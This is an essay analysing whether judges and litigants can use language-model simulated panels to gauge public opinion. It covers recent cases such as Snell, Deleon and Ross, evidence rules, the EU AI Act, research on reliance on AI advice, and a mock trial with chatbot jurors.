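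Archie Morgan, the plaintiff in the V2X case, kept protection for his own preparation, but he had to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential documents. Judge Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from entering such documents into any AI service unless a contract restricts how the service uses them. She acknowledged that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage, because providers may offer such contracts only to organizations, or at a price that one person is unlikely to pay.

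## When a judge may consult a simulated panel

A bad simulation is more dangerous when a judge trusts it than when a litigant does, because the litigant mostly harms her own case, while the judge can end someone else's. Arbel still thinks judges should be allowed to consult simulated panels. Judges already guess how ordinary people see things, usually alone and without evidence, and an inexpensive simulation might catch some of the bad guesses.

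His examples come mostly from consumer law. In *Becerra v. Dr Pepper/Seven Up* (2019), a federal appeals court held that reasonable consumers would not take the word "diet" in a soft drink's name as a promise of weight loss. In 2024 the same court rejected a claim that batteries advertised as lasting "up to 50% longer" had misled shoppers. Both suits ended before the parties had gathered evidence. In a 2019 dispute between two yogurt makers, however, Danone had commissioned a survey about Chobani's "33% less sugar" claim, and the judge found it persuasive evidence that most consumers misunderstood the claim.

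Arbel also argues that simulation would make judges more candid. A judge who writes "No reasonable person would think so" seems to be describing the public, but may really be deciding what the law should protect. If the opinion also reported a simulated panel's answer, a judge who ruled the other way would have to defend the ruling as a choice. He imagines Judge Wood noting in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* that a model predicted 68% of teenagers would see the commercial as an offer, then explaining why contract law gave her reason to discount that figure.

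This second argument depends on the first. A judge who departs from a panel's answer departs from public opinion only if the panel matches the public. If it doesn't, she may end up defending herself against a model's mistake. She can also avoid explaining an awkward result by leaving it out of her opinion, so the argument works only if judges have to report every panel they run.

### Which legal tests turn on public opinion

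How much a panel could help depends on the legal test. Arbel divides tests of reasonableness into those based on what people think, those based on what they ought to do, and those that mix the two.

Consumer deception is his clearest example of a descriptive test. Whether a label would mislead a reasonable shopper is close to a plain question of fact, so he thinks a panel raises the fewest concerns here. But under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and models often miss minority views. Suppose that 20% of shoppers think a juice "made from natural fruit" contains no artificial flavors. A panel with too little disagreement might report that almost nobody thinks so, and the judge would dismiss a good claim.

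The Hand formula is a normative test, since it can require a precaution that most jurors would have skipped. Arbel would not let a simulated panel decide a normative question, but he thinks a court could learn from the panel's answer that it is departing from common opinion.

Negligence is partly a factual question about what careful people do and partly a question about what they should do. A panel asked whether a company was negligent will blend the two in its verdict. A judge who wants only the factual part should ask what people in the company's position usually do or expect of others. Even then, she would rarely decide negligence herself. Before trial, she usually decides whether reasonable jurors could disagree about it.

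### A police chase on film

*Scott v. Harris* shows how hard that task can be. In 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop 19-year-old Victor Harris for speeding, and he led them on a high-speed chase. Deputy Timothy Scott ended it by ramming Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralyzed. Harris sued, arguing that the ramming was an unreasonable use of force under the Fourth Amendment.

At summary judgment, courts normally accept the injured person's version of disputed facts. The Supreme Court declined to do so in *Scott v. Harris* because a camera in a police car had filmed the chase in which Harris was injured, and eight justices thought the video left no room for his claim that he had not endangered anyone. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed. The Court put the video on its website so that the public could judge.

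For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed the video to 1,350 Americans. A majority agreed with the Court on the main issues, but opinions differed sharply along cultural and ideological lines. Black viewers, people with low incomes and liberals were among those more likely to side with Harris. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to settle disputed facts in ways that support the groups they belong to. According to the abstract, the Court's result might be defensible, but its insistence that there was only one reasonable view of the facts is not.

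The case raises a factual question, how much danger Harris's driving created, and a constitutional one, whether that danger justified ramming him. Arbel treats constitutional questions of this kind as a balancing of interests that popular opinion does not control. A survey of viewers bears mainly on the factual question. The Court could have accepted that viewers disagreed about the danger and still ruled for Scott, if it was willing to hold that the Constitution allows an officer to ram a fleeing driver even on the facts most favorable to the driver.

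A simulated panel might have helped the justices notice who would disagree. Kahan and colleagues recommend that before a judge ends a case on the ground that no reasonable juror could see it differently, she try to picture the jurors who would. If she can imagine only a few eccentrics, she should go ahead, but if those who would disagree belong to a recognizable group, she should stop and think hard. Personas of varied backgrounds could prompt her to picture such jurors, even if the panel's percentages were unreliable.

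The percentages could also have wrongly reassured the Court. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quarter of viewers sided with Harris, that opinions about the danger followed a bell curve, and that a simulation got the average right. Among 1,350 real viewers, about 340 would side with Harris. If the simulated opinions had only 24% of the real spread, as in the Singapore survey study, about three would. If they kept 85% of the real variance, as in the study that transferred answers between surveys, about 310 would. The first panel would support the Court's claim that no reasonable juror could disagree, while the second would refute it. A judge who saw only one panel could not tell whether it understated the disagreement.

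Unless the model watched the film, someone would also have to describe the chase, and the description would steer the panel. The majority compared it to a frightening Hollywood car chase, while Stevens thought other drivers had pulled over as they would for an ambulance. Running the case through a model today would not settle the matter, because the opinions and the survey have been public for more than fifteen years and are very likely in its training data.

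### Asking what a word means

Judges who have written about consulting chatbots began with a smaller question. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, had to decide whether an insurer should have defended James Snell in a suit over a child's injury on a trampoline. Snell had set the trampoline into the ground, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden border. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

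Judge Kevin Newsom looked up "landscaping" in several dictionaries and could not find one test that fit. Some definitions seemed to exclude walkways, and others left out work done for practical reasons, such as regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a gut feeling that it wasn't landscaping, but he could not say why. He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer included paths, fences and water features, and both decorative and practical purposes, which fit his own sense of the word.

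They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, and Google's Bard was less definite. Newsom wrote that asking this "ultimate question" might have been a mistake. The answers did not affect the outcome, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Newsom joined the court's opinion against Snell and wrote separately to suggest that judges consider using models alongside dictionaries. His main reason was that developers train the models on enormous amounts of everyday writing.

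Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the Eleventh Circuit (2024) reviewed the sentence of a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Dictionaries define the two words but not the phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what it ordinarily means, ten times each, every time in a new chat. The wording varied, but the answers all centered on bodily contact or some physical object. He concluded, as he had from the dictionaries, that pointing a gun at someone from a distance does not physically restrain them. He still voted to uphold the longer sentence because the court's earlier decisions bound him.

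Newsom first worried about the variation, then decided that it was a good sign, reasoning that millions of Americans asked what the phrase means would also give answers that differ in the details but share a common core. This comparison is too generous to the models. People's answers differ because they learned the language in different places and circumstances, whereas the variation in one model's answers is mostly random. Thirty answers from three models show that those models are consistent, but a survey would still be needed to establish whether the public agrees with them.

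The definitions also didn't settle how to read the phrase, on which federal appeals courts disagree. By Judge Robin Rosenbaum's count in the same case, at least five require more than pointing a gun and giving orders, while four others side with the Eleventh Circuit's broader reading. The First Circuit, one of those four, upheld the longer sentence for robbers who had pointed guns and blocked a victim's path. One of Claude's ten answers listed blocking a person's path as a form of physical restraint. An answer that a clerk got from an OpenAI model, with the randomness set to zero, excluded verbal commands. Judges on either side of the disagreement could therefore have quoted a model's answer in support.

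Newsom's research has not changed the rule. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) repeated the broad reading in a later robbery case, citing *Deleon*. Lawyers are still discussing the method, and Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) examines whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies.

### A dog in a hot car

Asking how people would judge someone's conduct is a bigger step, and the D.C. Court of Appeals came close to taking it in *Ross v. United States* (2025). On a 98-degree afternoon, Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog during that time. A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and an animal control officer had testified that the dog "looked fine". The government argued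 that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

Two of the three appeals judges reversed the conviction because they thought common knowledge could not fill the gaps in the evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. To test his own sense of what everyone knows, he asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions is harmful, and the answer was an unequivocal yes. He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had reversed the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25 degrees, and the answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl thought both answers matched his common sense and the law.

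In a footnote, he conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also identify the forty-first element as niobium. He argued more modestly that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. This is sound, but it uses the chatbot as an encyclopedia. He asked whether the dog would suffer, when the dispute was about what ordinary people know. A model's answers are a poor guide to that because it can answer far more questions than they can.

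The majority responded by putting its own question to ChatGPT. In an earlier case, the court had held that jurors could not use common sense to conclude that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, so its confidence did not match the court's decisions. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*, and this time the answer depended on mileage and condition.

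Each side got an answer that supported its position by choosing its own question. Deahl's question about the dog included the heat, the time and the open windows, but left out the shade and the officer's opinion that the dog looked fine, the facts that had persuaded the majority. He had reason to omit the shade, since he read the police video as showing very little of it, but anyone writing a short prompt has to take a side on such disputes.

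The answers were also unstable. In the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*, Andrew Lim put the questions from both cases to newer models in April 2025. ChatGPT's answer about the trampoline now began by noting that it depends on the context. Its answer about the dog still matched Deahl's view that the harm was clear beyond a reasonable doubt. Claude's answer was that the hot car was extremely dangerous but that neither dog's case met the criminal standard.

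These judges asked the models for definitions, facts or the models' own conclusions. None ran a simulated panel or asked how a juror or a shopper would react. In *Ross*, the appeals court had to decide whether any rational fact-finder could have convicted. A simulated panel would address that question more directly, but it would also come closer to deciding the case.

### The case against polling for meaning

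The best-developed published criticism is *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), which objects to letting judges use a model to interpret legal texts, even assuming the model could match public opinion closely.

In a textbook puzzle, a sign bans vehicles from a park. Whether it covers a baby stroller depends on how much context the reader considers, such as the dictionary, the usual activities in parks or the harm the sign is meant to prevent. When a judge consults a model, part of that choice passes to whoever writes the prompt and part to the company that trained the model, whose part nobody in the courtroom can see. Some writers expect judges to try models and prompts until one agrees with them, as critics say judges already do with dictionaries, and call this "LLM-shopping".

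Pruss and Allen are also unimpressed by attempts to check a model against surveys. The legal scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several prompts on the question of what counts as a vehicle, and settled on one whose results came close to an existing survey of about 2,800 people, which covered bicycles, ambulances and other things. Pruss and Allen reply that this only reconstructs a known answer. That is a little unfair, since adjusting a tool on known answers is ordinary calibration. The way to test the prompt is to use it on other words and compare the results with new surveys.

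Their deeper objection is that judges can't determine ordinary meaning as a matter of fact alone. Textualists, the judges who give most weight to a law's wording, often describe ordinary meaning as what a hypothetical *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable takes a value judgment. This objection is persuasive for statutes but weaker in deception cases, where courts want to know what real shoppers understood and routinely accept surveys as evidence.

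During a 2020 oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts wondered aloud whether the best way to find a statute's natural meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen would object even to a perfect poll. They argue that the Constitution gives judges the job of deciding cases, and that a judge who handed a decision to the public would neglect her duty just as if she had tossed a coin. They also worry that once a judge has accepted a model's account of a phrase, there may be little left for her to decide. Newsom agrees that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically.

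Pruss and Allen would therefore tolerate a model as one flawed source on what "vehicle" means, but would never ask it whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule. This limit protects the judge's role, but Arbel's experiments compared models with people on whole cases, the kind of question the limit forbids. And in a deception case, a definition of "natural" would do little to help a judge who needs to know how shoppers read the label. For questions like that one, the better reason for caution is that the model's answer is evidence, which has to come through the parties.

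The linguist Jesse Egbert and the legal scholar Thomas Lee believe that ordinary meaning can be studied empirically, but they don't think asking a chatbot is a way to study it. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what text the models were trained on, and much of the later training relies on people who are not native speakers of English.

### Facts the parties never saw

Under Rule 2.9 of the American Bar Association's *Model Code of Judicial Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, a judge may not independently investigate the facts of a case, online or otherwise. She may consider only the evidence presented and facts suitable for *judicial notice*, which lets a court accept a fact without proof. Federal Rule of Evidence 201 limits judicial notice to facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, because they are either generally known in the area or come from a source whose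 accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned. A simulated panel's verdict does not qualify, because it is not generally known and does not come from such a source.

Looking up a word is different, because judges treat the meaning of a statute, and often of a contract, as a question of law that they may research freely. Newsom's question about "landscaping" was probably permitted. Deahl's question is harder to classify, because the government had to prove that those conditions would harm a dog. He called his queries "color commentary", and the rest of his dissent does not depend on them.

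The majority showed more concern about this. It cited a government website suggesting that air under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler, and a kennel club page suggesting that a thick coat can keep a dog cool. It said it was citing these pages only to show that common sense can be wrong, and was not relying on them because the two sides had no chance to test such claims at trial.

Defenders of simulation can argue that it is odd to let a judge dismiss a case because of her own untested hunch about shoppers but not let her check the hunch. However, everyone knows that judges bring their own experience to a case, and a lawyer can argue against an assumption that appears in an opinion or comes up at a hearing. A private query gives the lawyer nothing to argue against, and a number from a computer may carry more authority than a hunch.

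Another obstacle is that a simulated panel is hardest to bring in at the start of a suit, when judges have the least information. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint. Under Rule 12 of the federal civil rules, if she relies on outside material, she must treat the motion as one for summary judgment and let both sides respond with evidence.

The safest use would be for a judge to act only on a panel's disagreement. If a panel splits when she expected agreement, she can ask the parties to address the point, or let the case continue until there is real evidence. She learns little from a unanimous panel, because models agree too easily. Even this limited use could make a defendant who should have won at once pay for months of litigation.

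Judge John Howard, who joined the majority in *Ross*, wrote separately about judges' other duties. He pointed to the Model Code's rules on fairness, bias and competence, and doubted that ignorance of the technology would excuse a judge who relied on a biased tool. He worried most about confidentiality. If a judge uploads briefs to a service that trains on user input, this could reveal that she is on the panel before the court announces it, and a later query could leak her thinking before the decision. He was comfortable with his colleagues' queries because they contained nothing confidential and neither judge had delegated the decision.

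### Disclosure, rival prompts and court experts

Arbel accepts that judges would need procedural limits. He would have a court disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, and let each side challenge them and propose alternatives. He suggests borrowing the procedure for court-appointed experts.

In *Deleon*, Newsom printed all thirty answers with the question and the date, so a reader can find the one that mentions blocking someone's path and use it against his argument. Disclosure helps less if a judge does not mention every run, and even with it, no one can repeat the experiment once a company retires the model. Google had already replaced Bard by the time *Snell* came out.

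Rival prompts would show whether a result depends on wording, as the exchange about the Dodge Intrepid did. They can discredit a weak result but cannot establish a sound one, because only answers from real people would show which prompt was better. A wealthier party could also try far more prompts than its opponent and submit the one that helped its case most.

A judge could appoint an expert to run the panel under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which gives the parties more protection. The court must tell them whom it is appointing and for what, the expert must share any findings, and either side may depose the expert before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. A lawyer can't usefully cross-examine a chatbot but could ask the person who ran the panel how many versions she tried and how closely the model had matched real people's answers to similar questions. This would remove the secrecy,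 but also much of the savings that make simulation attractive. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, and an expert who has to defend the panel's accuracy may need to survey real people anyway.

### Rule 707 and official guidance

When a human expert testifies in federal court, Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that scrutiny by offering a machine's output without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to such evidence, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the judiciary's rulemaking calendar it cannot take effect before December 2027.

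The draft would cover a company that offered a simulated panel to prove that its label misled nobody. The company would have to show that the method is reliable for that kind of question, which would be difficult on current evidence. The draft would not cover a judge who runs a panel in her own office, because nobody would be offering the result as evidence. Only the conduct rules and official guidance apply to that use.

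That guidance is mostly cautious and general. The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, tells users to verify what AI produces, and suggests considering whether to disclose its use. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI as a secondary tool but does not recommend public chatbots for legal analysis. It also says judges generally need not describe the research behind a judgment, which is much less disclosure than Arbel wants. The District of Columbia's courts set up a task force on AI in March 2024, and Howard drew on its work in *Ross*.

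The European Union's AI Act goes further, classing as high-risk any system intended to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A simulated panel built for judges would probably qualify. The Act does not ban such tools, but it requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and appropriate accuracy, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. A court that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about a person must also tell that person. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

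Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because a judge could use it. A court that adopted a chatbot for deciding cases might change the chatbot's intended purpose, in which case the court would take on the developer's obligations under the Act.

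## How much weight a simulated judgment deserves

Rules on disclosure and human oversight don't specify how much weight a judge or lawyer should give a simulated panel's answer. *Warranted reliance* means giving the answer as much weight as its record of matching real people justifies. *Over-reliance* is giving it more weight than that, and *under-reliance* is giving it less.

All three describe the user rather than the tool. A judge over-relies on a simulator that is right nine times in ten if she treats its answers as certain, but she can safely use one that is right six times in ten if she lets it change her mind only a little. Neither habit guarantees the outcome, since an answer she weighed properly can still be wrong.

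Researchers who study how people work with machines use a related idea, "appropriate reliance," which *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes as accepting a tool's correct output and rejecting its incorrect output. Both rates can be measured, but only if someone later learns the right answer, and in a lawsuit about what the public thinks, usually nobody does. A judge can therefore assess her own reliance only by the tool's past record.

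### What a track record is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A judge with a case like *Leonard v. PepsiCo* thinks there is a 20% chance that most teenagers would take the offer of a fighter jet seriously. She runs a simulated panel of teenagers, and most of them take the offer seriously. On similar questions, such panels have matched human surveys 80% of the time, whichever way the surveys came out.

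Imagine 100 cases like this one. In 20 of them most teenagers really would take the offer seriously, and the panel gets 16 of those right. In the other 80 they would not, and the panel gets 16 of those wrong. So 32 panels favor "seriously", and half of them are correct. The judge should move from 20% to 50%:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.50

If the panels had matched surveys only 60% of the time, the same answer should move her to about 27%:

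(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.27

In cases like this, a judge who treated the 80% accurate panel's answer as settled would be wrong half the time, but keeping the starting estimate of 20% would mean ignoring useful evidence.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias toward one answer. Suppose the panels are right 95% of the time when most people would take an offer seriously, but only 65% of the time when they would not. If the two kinds of question came up equally often, the panels' overall accuracy would be 80%. But because they answer "seriously" too often, that answer should raise the judge's estimate of the chance that most people would take the offer seriously to only about 40%.

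For most legal questions, nobody has the record needed for this calculation. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, reviewed the state's court rules and bar guidance on AI and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that do not exist. A short record would not help much. If panels had matched surveys in 16 of 20 earlier disputes, a 95% interval for their accuracy would run from about 56% to 94%, and the judge's new estimate could be anywhere from 24% to 80%.

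The 68% in the opinion Arbel imagines for Judge Wood only illustrates how a judge might word such an opinion. Arbel reports no experiment behind the figure, so it is not evidence about teenagers.

When a party also has some human answers, Bang and colleagues offer a way to combine them with a simulation:

(n × survey share + w × simulated share) / (n + w)

A survey and a simulator can be combined by weighting the survey by the number of people surveyed and the simulator by the number of respondents it is worth. Suppose 30% of 100 surveyed teenagers take an offer seriously, and the estimate from a simulator worth 25 respondents is 68%. The combined estimate is about 38%. The simulator's weight need not be exact, because any weight up to twice the right one gives a better estimate, on average, than ignoring the simulator.

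If the judge makes a much larger mistake and counts 10,000 simulated sessions as 10,000 people, the combined estimate rises to almost 68%, and the survey hardly affects it. By Bang and colleagues' formula, an estimate made this way is about as accurate as a poll of 25 people, so she would have done better with the survey alone.

Even when a simulated judgment's worth is measured well, it is an average across questions. For the best model on the older surveys, the worst-predicted tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error. A judge with one case can't tell whether her question is one that the model predicts this badly.

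### How people respond to machine advice

Arbel advises treating a model's output as a "Bayesian prior", a starting estimate that later evidence revises. Mathematically, the order doesn't matter, since a judge who began with the panel's answer and then added her own hunch would also arrive at 50%. But people do not update by formula, and experiments suggest that the first number they see pulls their own estimate toward it, an effect called *anchoring*.

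Judges are also susceptible to anchoring. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a shoplifter caught for the twelfth time after hearing a prosecutor's sentencing demand that they knew was random. Such studies suggest that an irrelevant number can still affect how a judge reads the rest of a case. A simulated 68% looks relevant, so it may be harder to set aside.

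Fluent answers also seem to make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible shortcut.

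In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When people were paid for correct answers and fined for wrong ones, those with AI access consulted it a little less and improved to 17% correct, but those without AI got 33% under the same incentives. People also rarely declined to answer when the AI's advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it.

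Film trivia is very different from the questions courts decide, and the experiments do not measure how often AI advice is bad. The finding still matters for summary judgment, because a judge who does not know what teenagers would think can properly let the case go to a jury, and a confident answer from a simulated panel might make her less likely to do so.

People may also stay confident after an AI stops advising them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed.

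By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found no evidence of over-reliance when they reviewed studies of working judges who used risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. In the first randomized field trial, judges who received the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without them. The 70% overstates the scores' influence, because judges would often have reached the same decision anyway. Other studies found that judges often overrode the recommendations, and one found that the recommendations mattered less over time.

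Judges were sometimes right to discount the scores. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it did not have.

How judges treat risk scores may be a poor guide to how they would treat simulated panels. A bail judge sees defendants every day and has her own sense of who will return to court. She probably has no such practice in guessing what teenagers think of soft-drink commercials. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' use of AI, found that those with more professional experience relied on the advice less. If judges behave the same way, they would rely on simulations most for subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to spot mistakes.

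Jurors may not discount machines either. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two Japanese experiments, with about 1,700 people each, in which mock jurors received conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI in a murder case. They favored neither, which could mean that they respected both equally or that they ignored both.

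### Whether "adjuncts, not arbiters" is enough

Arbel's rule that models should only assist judges leaves responsibility with someone who can be disciplined and whose decisions can be appealed. It protects against over-reliance only if the judge is free to disagree with the panel of models, notices when the panel is wrong and has time to check.

The evidence is best on freedom to disagree, since judges often override risk scores. But judges can feel less free than they formally are. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight judges, describes one who felt more strongly directed to follow a risk tool than the training required. It also cites earlier research showing that people underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. So a judge's sincere statement that a simulated panel played no part in her ruling is weak evidence that it didn't.

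People's ability to notice an AI's errors depends on whether they have something to check its output against. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed cases in which a debt collector sought to win because the debtor had not responded. Some students had an AI assistant that recommended whether each legal requirement was met and linked each recommendation to quotations from the file. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than students without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

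A simulated panel offers no passage that a reader can look up to check its prediction, and the simulated jurors' reasons may make people more likely to rely on a wrong one. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, while explanations tied to checkable evidence could reduce it.

Williams makes a similar point about legal drafting. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by checking it, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Likewise, the only way to find the dissenters a simulated panel leaves out is to ask real people.

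Time is short in many courts. Worledge and colleagues estimate that research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, though six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. The court was not using an AI assistant for these reviews, so overloaded reviewers can approve nearly everything even without one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made pathologists rely more heavily on AI advice.

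Evidence from Pakistan is more encouraging. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges there to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. They estimate that a district with typical exposure to judges who had both the assistant and training tailored to it resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, a rough sign that quality did not suffer. The tailored training also shifted judges' use of the assistant toward tasks such as improving their prose and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Asking how the public would see a case is also open-ended and hard to verify.

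Public opinion may not supply the missing scrutiny. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) showed 7,651 people decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed that gap overall, even when the reviewer barely looked, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer can make a flawed process look legitimate.

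### Own view first, ranges and several models

The simplest protection is for the judge to write down her own estimate before she sees the panel's. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites evidence that people follow an algorithm's recommendation more closely when they see it at the start than when they have already given a provisional judgment. She can also decide in advance how far each possible answer will move her. For the judge who starts at 20%, the figures are:

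| Panel's record of matching surveys | Most simulated teenagers take the offer seriously | Most do not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 27% | 14% |

This may show that the panel isn't worth running. If she would end the case only when the chance fell below 10%, a panel that has been right 60% of the time could not change her ruling, whatever its answer.

Showing a range instead of a single percentage would make the number look less certain. If the simulator is as informative as about 25 respondents, a reported 68% should have a 95% range of roughly 50% to 86%, no matter how many sessions produced it. Methods like the one Huang and colleagues use to widen intervals can produce such a range, but they also need human answers to similar questions. Because simulators make a few very large errors, a range based on average accuracy will be too wide for most questions and far too narrow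 for some. Whether ranges make judges more cautious is an open question.

Consulting several models carries a risk, because a wrong answer can be more persuasive when they agree on it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Three advisors improved accuracy more than one did, but five added nothing further. When the advisors agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that wrong advice misled teams only 1.7% of the time when they had started with the right answer. The rate rose above 10% when several AIs gave the same wrong answer.

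Tsuchiya and Baba built their advisors to make different mistakes from one another, but language models share most of their mistakes. Bang and colleagues' sixteen models combined provided only as much information as 25 respondents, while the best model alone provided as much as 23.

In the fighter-jet example, agreement from a second panel with the same 80% record would justify moving the judge from 50% to 80% if the two panels' errors were unrelated. If the second panel repeated the first one's mistakes, its agreement would justify no move, and today's models are much closer to that case. She can learn more from a second model when it disagrees, since that is a reason to doubt both answers.

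## Whether simulation would displace juries and surveys

Even if judges and lawyers gave simulated panels the right weight, heavy use of the panels could leave ordinary people with less say in court. Lawmakers could let models serve as jurors. Parties and judges could end so many cases based on simulated forecasts that juries would hear even fewer than they do now. Litigants and regulators could stop asking real people what a label or brand name means to them. Only the first change would require new law, and it is the least likely. The other two could happen gradually, through decisions that nobody has to announce.

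### Models as jurors

In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school staged a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Joseph Kennedy, a professor there, designed the trial and presided over it. He set it in 2036, under a fictional "2035 AI Criminal Justice Act" that allowed AI juries. The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants an impartial jury, and the student acting as defense lawyer moved to dismiss the case because the jury was not human. The motion failed only because of the fictional law.

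A real court would very probably grant it. Seating models in criminal trials would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision that a jury need not consist of people. Civil cases leave more room. The Seventh Amendment's guarantee of a jury binds only federal courts, though most states have their own version, and people give up civil juries whenever they sign an arbitration clause. Simulated panels are therefore most likely to issue binding decisions through contracts that send disputes to them, and they would mostly replace arbitrators.

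The invented defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old. According to UNC School of Law, the evidence was that another student had demanded money from a white 15-year-old while Justus stood behind the victim and stared. The prosecution argued that his size and position helped the robber, and the defense argued that being present is not helping. At first, ChatGPT favored conviction, Claude favored acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit because the evidence did not show that Justus shared the robber's intent. Kennedy then revealed that he had based the trial on the case of a real teenager he had defended. The judge in that case had convicted quickly, and the state's court of appeals had affirmed.

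One staged trial can't show that the judge was prejudiced, or that the chatbots missed something any person in the room would have felt. Only the real teenager knows what he intended, so we have no correct answer to compare the verdicts with. The appeal doesn't provide one either, because an appeals court asks whether the evidence was enough to support a conviction, and evidence can be enough without being conclusive.

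The judge and the chatbots also had different evidence. The judge watched the real witnesses, while the chatbots read a transcript of law students playing roles, and the case depended on how frightening it was to have a much larger boy standing close by. The trial also compared chatbots with a judge, so it can't show how they differ from human jurors. (The Supreme Court held in 1971 that juveniles have no constitutional right to a jury.) Kennedy expects that real trials on these facts would produce a guilty verdict "a number of times", not necessarily every time, so a single acquittal doesn't show that the simulation was wrong.

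The models' deliberations also raised doubts. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models described themselves as undecided while reporting a confidence of about 0.55. A juror who is only 55% sure of guilt should vote to acquit, so the models may not have understood the standard of proof. In UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025), the law student Eli Lynn observes that the chatbots kept returning to mere presence and seemed to ignore whether the defendant knew the others involved, a fact a jury might have used to infer a shared plan.

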